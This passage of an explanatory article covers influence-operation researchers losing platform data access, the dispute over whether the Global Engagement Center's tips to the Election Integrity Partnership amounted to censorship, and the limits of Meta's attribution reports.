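Kunst and colleagues' proposal would require independent researchers to have more access to platform data, but they have lost some of the access they had. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, the tool Rogers and Righetti used to collect public posts, which also disabled their detection software. They have newer software that can work with Meta's replacement. Twitter used to share the posts of networks it had removed, and it released its data on the 2022 midterm networks one day before Elon Musk bought the company, now X. DiResta calls X's August 2026 takedown the company's first public one in years.

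The US government has also dismantled the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, accuses the centre of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. The alleged proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project that was started by the Stanford Internet Observatory and passed some reports to platforms. Such an arrangement would be a serious concern even if no official ordered a removal, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with a government may treat its tips as instructions, and a user whose post disappears may never learn that an official was involved.

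DiResta, who helped run the partnership, replies that the centre sent it 15 relevant tips, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. The researchers thought nine were worth passing on. DiResta says no tip contained a request to censor anything, and platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the partnership sent.

DiResta is defending her own work, but she links to the full documents, so others can check the count. Fifteen tips are strong evidence against a large censorship operation through this channel, but they don't settle complaints about the partnership's other reports to platforms or show whether any company felt pressure to act. If officials and researchers published every tip when they sent it, users and courts could judge such claims without waiting years for leaked documents.

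Researchers who continue this work also face growing barriers to data access and difficulty getting funding, and some are targeted for their research, according to the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe).

Meta still publishes its own findings on the foreign influence networks it disrupts, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) names Russia, Iran and China as the leading sources. In CSET's *Old Meets New in Online Influence*, the researcher Josh Goldstein says that Meta's threat reports contain some of the field's strongest attributions. But outsiders usually have to trust Meta's account of the login records behind these attributions, and those records reveal less when an operator rents home internet connections.

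Such reports are also unlikely to cover a hub whose supporters all use their own names, because Meta's definition depends on false identities. The public knows about paid recruits and coordination apps mostly from leaked documents, a few public hashtags and reporters who signed up to receive the instructions.
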